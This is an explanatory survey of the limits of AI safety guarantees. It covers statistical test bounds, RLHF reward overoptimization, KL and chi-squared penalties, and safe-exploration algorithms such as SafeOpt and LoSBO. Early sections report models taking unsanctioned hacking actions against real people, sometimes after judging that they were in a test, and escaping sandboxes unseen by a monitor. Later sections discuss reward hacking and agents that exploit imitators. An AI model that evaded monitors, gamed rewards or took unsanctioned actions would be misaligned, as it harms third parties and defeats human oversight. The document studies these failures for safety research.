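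The worst case may be far from the truth, since a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, Anthropic connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

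Believing that it is being tested could make a model either less harmful or more harmful. In July 2026 AISI gave the model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation for AISI in simulations. In its reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model's belief that it was in a test may therefore have made it more harmful.

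Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model thought it was in a simulation. This also makes sense statistically, because nine failures in 43 runs imply a failure rate of roughly 10% to 36% in that setting, whatever the model believed, and the setting turned out to include real people. A clean result is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in AISI's follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More clean runs of the same test would not settle this, because either would produce them.

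### What a current safety judgement rests on

Counting failures in tests can't establish very low failure rates, so developers combine test results with other arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Its claims include that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, and that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The report bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

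The independent evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

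Unlike a count of clean trials, an argument from limited capability doesn't require test inputs that resemble real ones, because a model that can't carry out an attack won't do so on any input. But the tests do have to bring out the model's full ability, which is why hidden abilities matter so much to Anthropic's case. The argument also stops holding as models improve. In November, METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

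### Sampling real use and recalibrating

The most direct fix is to sample from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or running a small beta test. A random sample of live traffic includes requests from actual attackers, and a model can't distinguish the sampled requests from the others if the developer selects them afterwards. But the failures in the sample are real, so this only works where the developer can tolerate them. The sample also becomes outdated when users, tools or the model change.

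The bound also depends on how many failures are detected. If a monitor detects only a fraction s of them, the bound after n apparently clean trials is 3/(sn), so a monitor that misses half the failures doubles the bound. Detection can be hard, as Anthropic found when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and agent logs found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

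Dividing these numbers gives one incident per 120 million transcripts, but that average is misleading. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests from a single outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The rate in those tests was much higher, and an incident of this kind may have been impossible in most of the other transcripts.

A developer can certify a lower failure rate by testing a model and its monitor separately. Suppose the model completes 10,000 trials without failing, which bounds its failure rate at 0.03%, and the monitor catches all 300 failures that testers planted, which bounds its miss rate at 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most three undetected failures per million uses, with at least 90% confidence. Certifying that rate directly would take a million trials without a failure. Bensalem and colleagues propose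 a similar chain of separately certified checks for agents, but they list the loss of guarantees under changing conditions as another open problem.

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches real failures as reliably as planted ones. Recent tests give reason to doubt that it does. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An estimate based on earlier models would therefore have been far too low for this one. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. In AISI's technical paper on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,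 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

When conditions keep changing, the developer can recalibrate continuously. *Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the system's level of caution after every response without changing the model's weights. Suppose the level starts at 0 and the system declines all requests whenever the level is 1 or higher. For a target failure rate of 1%, each failure raises the level by 0.0099 and each response without a failure lowers it by 0.0001. The level can never go above 1.01, because the system can't fail while it is declining all requests. Adding up the steps shows that a million requests can produce at most 10,101 failures, even if an adversary chooses the requests and their order.

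That is a strong result for a threshold set without a model of the world. Like a regret bound, it limits a total, so it can't prevent the first failure or a run of about a hundred in a row. It also depends on feedback after every response. If users report only half of the failures, the procedure counts the others as successes and loosens the threshold after each one, and the true failure rate can settle at 2%.

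## Reward models with low error and policies with high regret

Standard chatbot training optimizes a policy against a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much people would like a reply. This causes the same problem as training against a certified safety judge. A theorem may guarantee that the reward model's average error is small, but the policy trained against it, which produces the replies users receive, can still have high regret.

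### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers start from a pretrained model that they have tuned on example replies. This *reference model* writes two replies to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that every reply has a true reward r and that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))). A reply whose reward is higher by 1 then wins 73% of the time. Developers fit the reward model to these choices and use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write higher-scoring replies. We can treat a whole reply as a single action, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) does.

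A PAC guarantee for the reward model covers replies like those the reference model generated. Policy training itself causes a distribution shift towards replies that the reward model scores highly, whether or not those scores are accurate.

### Error-regret mismatch

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. The good one has a true reward of 0.99, and the reward model scores it correctly. The bad one has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. If the bad reply makes up 0.1% of the data, the reward model's average error is only 0.001. A policy that maximizes the score always gives the bad reply, and its regret is 0.99.

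*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) calls the combination of low reward-model error and high policy regret an *error-regret mismatch*. For a given error tolerance and regret level, a data distribution is *unsafe* if some reward model's error on it is within the tolerance, but a policy optimal for that model has regret at or above the given level.

The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected error does guarantee low regret. The reason is easy to see for single actions. The policy prefers a worse reply to the best one only if the reward model overrates the first or underrates the second, and the two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. If every reply makes up at least a share p of the data, these errors add at least p × regret to the average error ε. The regret is therefore at most

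ε / p.

In the example this is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, very close to the true value. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, the average error would have to be below 0.00001. If errors are always of size 1, confirming this takes about 300,000 test replies without an error, which is feasible.

For a real chatbot, p is far smaller. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible 100-token replies, so the least likely one has probability at most 10^−450. The bound is informative only when the average error is below that, and no test could confirm an error that small.

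The second main result is that, for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch. In the single-action case, if a bad reply makes up less than ε of the data, a reward model can overrate it by 1 and still have an average error below ε. When there are more than 1/ε bad replies, at least one must be this rare, however the developer collects the data. For ε = 0.001, 1,001 bad replies are enough, and almost any prompt has many more.

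These worst-case results show that some reward model within the tolerance would lead to a bad policy, but the developer's model may be better. Its errors on rare replies might be small, or might mostly be underestimates, which do little harm. But optimization favors replies with high scores, so one overrated reply that the policy can find is enough to make the policy bad. Average error is a poor indicator of whether such a reply exists.

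### Coverage

How far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy π depends on how much more often π gives each reply than the reference model does. The *coverage coefficient* C is the average of the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) over replies y drawn from π. It equals 1 if the two policies are the same and grows when π favors replies that were rare in the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a bound of this form:

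average error under π ≤ √(C × mean squared error under the reference model).

The policy that always gives the bad reply has C = 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. The mean squared error is 0.001, so the bound is 1, which equals the reward model's error on this policy's replies. A policy that gives the bad reply 1% of the time has C = 1.08, and the bound falls to 0.033.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this dependence is unavoidable. For any method of choosing replies with an imperfect reward model, there are cases where its regret against a policy with coverage C is at least a quarter of the square-root expression. A developer can therefore hope to match a good policy if its replies were common in the data, but has no guarantee of doing so if they were rare.

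Deployment adds another source of error because users' prompts differ from those in the training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) splits a square-root version of the coefficient into a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in policy. If the first is 3 and the second is 10, the bound on the error is 30 times what it was on the training data. Keeping the policy close to the reference model reduces only the second factor.

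### The KL penalty

The usual way to limit the change in policy is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the new policy's replies. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training then maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence, because a policy that maximized the score alone might exploit the reward model's errors. The best policy under this penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/β).

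With β = 0.1, the penalty works well in the example with two replies, where the bad reply's share rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. The good reply already scores 0.99, so the policy has almost nothing to gain by moving away from it. The penalty is much less effective when high scores are rare, which is when developers most want to improve the policy.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, an ordinary reply with a reward of 0.5 makes up half of the data. Two rare replies make up 0.05% each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The remaining replies also have a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the two, so the reward model may swap their scores.

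If it does, and β is 0.072, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the worthless rare reply half the time. That policy's regret is 0.25 compared with always giving the ordinary reply. Raising β to 0.15 lowers the regret to 0.03, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of β works well.

They propose a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which equals C − 1 up to a constant factor and so tracks coverage directly. With the same β of 0.072, this penalty leaves the worthless reply with a probability of about 0.4%. It lets a reply's probability grow by a factor of at most about 15, while the KL penalty allows a factor of a million.

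The theorem guarantees low regret against any policy that the data cover well, which supports the choice of penalty, but the bound is too loose to establish a particular level of safety for a large model. Apart from constants, the bound is √(C × ln(|Π|/δ) / n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of comparisons. For a billion 64-bit parameters, a million comparisons and perfect coverage (C = 1), this is about 210, although regret can't exceed 1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

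The KL penalty can also let rare disasters become common, because it rules out only outcomes that are impossible under the reference model. Suppose the reference model causes some disaster in one in a billion conversations, and training keeps the divergence below 10 nats per conversation. The new policy could then cause that disaster in about half of all conversations.

Song and colleagues therefore also assume a coverage condition: no policy within the divergence limit makes any reply much more likely than the reference model does. Under this condition, they prove a guarantee for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization, which takes less compute and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, needs this condition to hold for all policies, however far they are from the reference model.

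*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* also proves that a reward model with low error can still produce a policy with high regret when training penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls one such penalty, the KL penalty, a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward.

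### When the reference model is an imitator

So far, the reference model has been harmless. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that in practice it is only an imitation of people we trust, and argue that a better imitator may not solve the problem.

Part of the difficulty is that KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose a trusted person never sends threats and an imitator sends one 0.1% of the time. The imitator predicts the person almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

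The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs a higher prior weight. For each hypothesis, there is a modified version that makes the same predictions until some simple event that has never happened before, such as the calendar reaching a certain year, and then predicts that the person will do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both versions fit the data so far equally well, so if the modification adds Δ bits to the program, the modified version has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

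The imitator therefore has to assign that small probability to the person turning into a reward maximizer. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward diverges from the imitator by at most about 0.69 × Δ nats over the rest of its life. With Δ = 1,000 bits, that is 693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

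This failure occurs even though realizability holds. It matters for safety if maximizing the reward is harmful, and Cohen and colleagues assume it is for very capable agents that could take control of their own reward. The ideal imitator can't run on any computer, so they looked for a similar effect in a real language model.

Their experiment used the base version of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, which had been trained only to predict text. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Episodes ended after 256 tokens. The researchers built the policy so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per episode, instead of using an ordinary penalty for divergence.

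The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty lines. The student tended to reply with an empty line, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agents used most of their KL budget early on to start this pattern, and continuing it added almost no further KL divergence. Agents with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these exchanges into an episode. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

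A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They also tried longer episodes with the same total divergence budget. Empty replies became no less frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence.

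The experiment is good evidence that an agent with a modest KL budget can lock an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It is weaker evidence for the full argument. Silence was easy to learn and did no serious harm, and the results come from six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. The experiment also does not show whether Mixtral gave silence some probability because it was behaving like a cautious Bayesian predictor or because it modelled such conversations poorly. The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree, but nobody yet knows how to approximate it for a large model.

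### Heavy-tailed errors

The examples so far had rewards between 0 and 1. Many reward models have no upper limit, so the outcome also depends on how rare extreme scores are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small divergence from that model. If the high scores come from errors, the true reward need not improve at all.

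For instance, if a policy produces replies that score above one million in one case out of 100,000, those replies add at least 10 to the average score. If the reference model exceeds a score t with probability 1/t^3, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.0003 nats. The divergence rises to about 10 nats if the reference model has a light tail, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t.

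If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, then in theory loosening the KL penalty increases the true reward without limit, provided that reward has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. Their search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026 while adding over 13 nats of KL divergence. They suspect that independence fails in practice, because policies still overoptimize reward models that appear to have light tails.

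In a follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with one based on *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes large probability ratios more severely. One version of this divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in score. This rules out runaway scores but doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

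Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to make the tails heavier. They used a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but were much more stable under the Rényi penalties. They don't claim that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails.

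### Evidence from real models and current practice

Overoptimization is common in real models. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites documented cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits weaknesses in whatever evaluates it. These cases come from training with human feedback, language-model judges, automated benchmarks and scoring rubrics.

In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N replies and the system returns the one with the highest score. In the first example above, the system returns the bad reply 0.1% of the time for N = 1, 63% for N = 1,000 and 99% for N = 5,000. Huang, Block and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with several language models and a real reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, although the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. A sampling method based on the chi-squared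 penalty avoided the decline.

These results confirm the mechanism, but they don't show that deployed models come close to the worst case. The decline on GSM8K was gradual, and the collapse under heavy tails followed a deliberate change to the scores. A developer who measures true quality can also stop training when that quality begins to fall, which works for common failures but not for very rare ones.

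The theory supports penalizing a policy for moving away from the data, preferably with a penalty that tracks coverage rather than the KL penalty. However, the paper on Wasserstein methods cites large-scale training runs from 2025 that dropped the KL penalty and still improved reasoning. In one case, the rewards came from fixed rules, which avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but a policy can still exploit any difference between the rules and what the developer wanted.

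The theory more strongly supports collecting fresh comparisons. Once the policy in the first example always gives the bad reply, every new sample contains it, and the reward model's average error on the new data is 1 instead of 0.001. A few comparisons with the good reply would expose the problem. Huang and colleagues describe feedback on the model's current replies as a costly remedy for overoptimization. *How to post-train on a surrogate* also chooses where to collect labels, by planning for the worst reward function in a stated class.

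Each round of new comparisons exposes only the errors that the current policy exploits. If a reward model overrated a thousand unrelated replies, correcting them all could take a thousand rounds. In practice, one correction often fixes many similar errors, but there is no general theorem about how many. The rounds also have to happen before deployment, unless the setting is low-stakes.

Fresh labels help only if people can recognize a bad reply. The "true reward" in all these theorems is the quantity that explains the raters' choices. If raters consistently prefer a convincing wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, a reward model with no error will score the wrong answer higher, and the policy will learn to be convincing. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that every method of learning rewards relies on assumptions about human psychology that are unlikely to be exactly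 right, and treats the effect of small violations of them as a crucial question for the field.

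## Safe exploration theorems in robotics and control

New comparisons correct a reward model only after the policy has exploited its errors. That is too late if one bad trial can wreck a robot. Researchers in robotics and control have therefore proved theorems that cover every trial during learning.

### How SafeOpt works

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt searches for the best setting of a machine or a medical treatment. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x) and is safe if that score is at least a threshold h. Testing a setting reveals its score plus noise.

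The search starts from at least one setting already known to be safe. SafeOpt then models f with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. For every setting, the model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near tested settings and larger farther away. The confidence interval for f(x) runs from μ − kσ to μ + kσ, and a larger k makes the search more cautious.

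SafeOpt also needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how steeply f can change. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

(lower end of the interval at x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the safety threshold h is 0, the Lipschitz constant L is 2, and the lower end of the confidence interval at a tested setting is 0.6. Every setting within a distance of 0.3 then joins the safe set. The algorithm tests only settings in this set. Among those that might be the best or might enlarge the set, it picks the one with the widest confidence interval.

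The theorem assumes that the starting settings are safe, that the noise is bounded and that L is correct. It also requires an upper bound on the *norm* of f, which measures how large and how wiggly f is relative to the model's assumptions. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt ever tests is safe. After a finite number of tests, it also finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can safely reach.

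Here δ caps the chance of even one unsafe test in the whole run, which no regret bound does. A company that tuned 1,000 machines with δ = 1% should still expect up to ten of them to undergo an unsafe test, but it could choose a smaller δ. Avoiding unsafe tests can make SafeOpt miss the best setting, because it will never cross an unsafe gap to reach a better safe region beyond it.

### A drone and a spinal implant

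Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, reported the first use of the algorithm on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone. They tuned two numbers in the controller for the drone's position along one axis, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed it. In each test the drone had five seconds to move one meter. Starting from a stable but poor controller, the algorithm found a fast and smooth one in 30 flights, and no flight used a setting below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimizer of this type would have started with an unstable setting, because the model was most uncertain there.

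However, the theorem didn't cover these flights, because the researchers set k to 2 and dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they saw as one more parameter to tune. On their own, 30 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, even if we treat the flights as independent.

The medical work began with recorded data from rats with spinal injuries. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), a related algorithm chose stimulation patterns for a patient with paralysis in all four limbs. The patient did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks, using an implant with 32 electrode channels. The algorithm never chose an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns were clearly better than the physicians' best pattern.

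This is an impressive result, but it comes from one patient. The theorem also assumes stationarity, meaning that the patient's response to a pattern stays the same throughout. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which matters because the therapy aims to change how the patient responds.

In psychiatry, measurements may be too noisy for standard Bayesian optimization to work reliably. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated patients with realistic noise. When the treatment effect was small, the standard methods did not consistently find the best settings, mainly because they tested too often at the boundaries of the parameter range.

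### The constant that nobody knows

The drone team had a practical reason to set k by hand. In the original theorem,

k² = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ),

where B bounds the square of the norm, t is the number of tests and γ measures how much those tests can reveal about f. With 20 tests, δ = 1% and γ as low as 1, k is at least 363. An interval that extends 363 standard deviations in each direction will rarely clear a threshold, so the algorithm would hardly ever leave its starting point.

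Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of uses a guess for k, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They recommend a newer formula, in which k is the norm of f plus a term for the noise. If the norm is 10, k must be above 10, more than five times the most common guess of 2.

To see whether this matters, they ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10, with 20 tests per run. The table shows performance as how far the final choice got from the threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

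| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| New formula, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| New formula, correct norm (10) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| New formula, norm set too high (20) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Slope and noise limits only (LoSBO) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

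The theorem limits unsafe runs to at most 1% for each function, so the column for the worst function shows whether the guarantee holds. With k = 2, more than a quarter of the runs on that function were unsafe. With the norm set too low, the average unsafe rate is below 1%, but the rate on the worst function is still well above it.

Using the correct norm restores safety, but nobody knows it in a real application. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) states that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable bound on the norm from what they know about a machine. Even a cautious guess is hard to identify, and a very cautious one stops the algorithm from exploring.

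Their repair, LoSBO, takes the norm out of the safety rule. It requires only the slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. A new setting joins the safe set if

(measured score at a tested setting) − E − L × distance ≥ h.

The true score at the tested setting is at least the measurement minus E, and it can fall by at most L × distance between that setting and the new one. So if L and E are correct, every test is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process now only chooses which safe setting to test next, so a bad model can waste tests but can't cause an unsafe one. In exchange, LoSBO loses the guarantee of finding the best reachable setting, although it performed best in the experiments.

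An engineer still needs a value for L. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. They suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating L from tests on the machine doesn't solve the problem, because those tests would already have to be safe. Still, an engineer can often say how quickly a motor's response changes with a setting, so an assumption about L is much easier to check than one about the norm.

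### Bounds on total violations

SafeOpt treats each test as a separate trial that doesn't change the machine's state. For agents whose actions have lasting effects, theorists use *constrained Markov decision processes*. The agent moves through a series of states, collecting rewards and incurring costs, and its policy must keep the expected total cost per episode below a limit.

Many theorems in this area allow the learner to exceed the cost limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) cites a 2020 result in which both the regret and the total violation grow like √T over T episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The total violation is the sum of the excess cost in each episode, so a safe episode can't cancel out an unsafe one. Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000, so ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound permits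 1,000 episodes that each exceed the limit by 1, or 100,000 that each exceed it by 0.01. The average violation per episode goes to zero, but that is good enough only in a low-stakes setting.

If an opponent controls the costs, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation when regret is measured against the best choice that meets the limits on average. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2009 proof of this.

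Theorems that guarantee zero constraint violations assume that the learner already has a safe policy, with a known margin between its expected cost and the limit. The algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) runs only this policy until it has enough data to certify other policies as safe. Zuo and Stradi analyze a method that mixes the known policy with new ones from the start.

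Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a crash per episode, and the known policy crashes at most 0.5% of the time. A new policy might crash every time, but if the learner runs it at random in 0.5% of episodes and the known policy in the rest, the overall chance of a crash is still under 1%. Under the theorem, this counts as zero violations because the limit applies to the expected cost. Over a million episodes, the same limit allows about 10,000 crashes.

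Caution also costs reward. Zuo and Stradi prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret bound is

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

where ρ is the largest margin that any policy has. If some policy never crashes, ρ is 0.01 in this example, and the formula gives about 120,000 over a million episodes. Without a known safe policy, an earlier algorithm can search for one, but its bound on the total violation is of order 1/ρ⁴. That is 100 million here, which is vacuous for a million episodes.

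### What a language-model agent lacks

A safe starting set is the easiest of SafeOpt's requirements for a language-model agent to meet. The agent could start by refusing every request, or by only reading files in a closed environment. Neither behavior is safe in every situation, since refusing to call for help in an emergency can do harm, but developers can often find a limited task where one of them is safe.

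The safety signal is harder to get for an AI agent than for the drone. The drone produced a numerical score within five seconds, and a declining score gave warning before a crash. Harm from an agent is often sudden, and people may discover it months later or never. A language-model judge could score each action immediately, but LoSBO would then need a limit E on the judge's worst error. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge can give a disastrous action a 1 when it should get a 0, E is 1. Even a perfect score minus E is then 0, so the rule adds no new actions for any threshold above 0.

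The biggest obstacle is finding a measure of distance under which nearby actions are similarly safe. A command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by one character from a command that deletes everything on the disk. Suppose their safety scores are 1 and 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If we measure distance in characters, L must be at least 1 per character. Testing the safe command then certifies only commands within half a character of it. No other command is that close, so the safe set never grows.

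Measuring distance between a model's internal representations of the commands doesn't solve this by itself. If the two representations are 0.01 apart, L must be at least 100, and only points within 0.005 of the safe command can be certified. Such distances may still help an agent notice that a situation is unfamiliar, but a certificate requires a proven limit on how fast safety can change. The number of dimensions is also a problem. The drone's grid had 100 values for each of two parameters, and with ten parameters it would have 10^20 points. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version of LoSBO that doesn't need a grid, but only for moderately many dimensions, and a language model's representations have thousands.

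An agent can also change its environment as it acts, so a command that was safe before may later be harmful. SafeOpt cannot represent such changes, and certifying that one action is safe does not guarantee that a sequence of actions will avoid a trap.

### Attempts with language models

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats writing text as a constrained decision process in which each token is an action. It builds on an earlier theorem about learning constraints from safe examples. If several policies are safe and costs are linear in some known features, any policy whose average features are a mixture of theirs is also safe. This gives a region of safe behavior without requiring any unsafe trials.

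Their own method, SaP, uses the same geometry without the guarantee. It trains a classifier to separate the model's internal representations of texts labeled safe from those of texts labeled unsafe, using a set of flat boundaries. When the representation of what the model is about to write falls on the unsafe side, SaP shifts it back towards the safe side. In tests with three open models and nine kinds of attack, SaP made attacks succeed much less often without reducing the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test.

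This is useful as a filter, but it isn't safe exploration, because SaP learns from unsafe examples, including successful attacks. Its classifier was also right on only 84% to 91% of test examples, depending on the model. The shape of the safe region is uncertain too. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) finds that cones tend to work better than flat boundaries for some categories of harm.

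In *LLINBO*, Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025) use a language model inside a classical optimizer. The model proposes settings to test, and the algorithm decides whether to follow its advice or go back to the standard method. They prove sublinear regret without assuming that the model's advice is any good, and they tried the method on a 3D-printing task. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that each test is safe.

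LoSBO could supply that missing guarantee for a physical task. Its proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm picks the next setting from the safe set, so a language model could pick it. Engineers would still have to establish L and E for the machine, and software outside the model would have to reject every proposed setting outside the safe set.

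## Delegative reinforcement learning

If nobody can define the kind of similarity that SafeOpt relies on, a learner can get the missing safety information from a mentor. Kosoy proves a regret bound for such a learner in an environment that may contain traps, with only a single run and no resets.

For any task a person can do, somebody already knows how to avoid its traps, but that knowledge is often partly intuitive and hard to specify. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the learner therefore hands individual decisions to a mentor and learns by watching the mentor's choices.

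### The setting

The environment has finitely many states, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. At each step the learner sees the state and either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor picks an action and the learner sees which one. The action has the same effect as if the learner had taken it.

A reward n steps in the future has a weight proportional to γ^n, where γ is slightly below 1. Roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, and this number is called the *horizon*. The weights add up to 1, so regret lies between 0 and 1. Regret is again measured against an optimal policy that is in charge from the start.

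Kosoy requires that, in every state, the mentor never takes an action that loses value in the long run and takes an optimal action with probability greater than some number ε. The mentor can otherwise be mediocre.

The learner begins with N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how often the mentor takes each action in each state. One hypothesis must be true, and the mentor must meet both requirements under every hypothesis.

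### The algorithm

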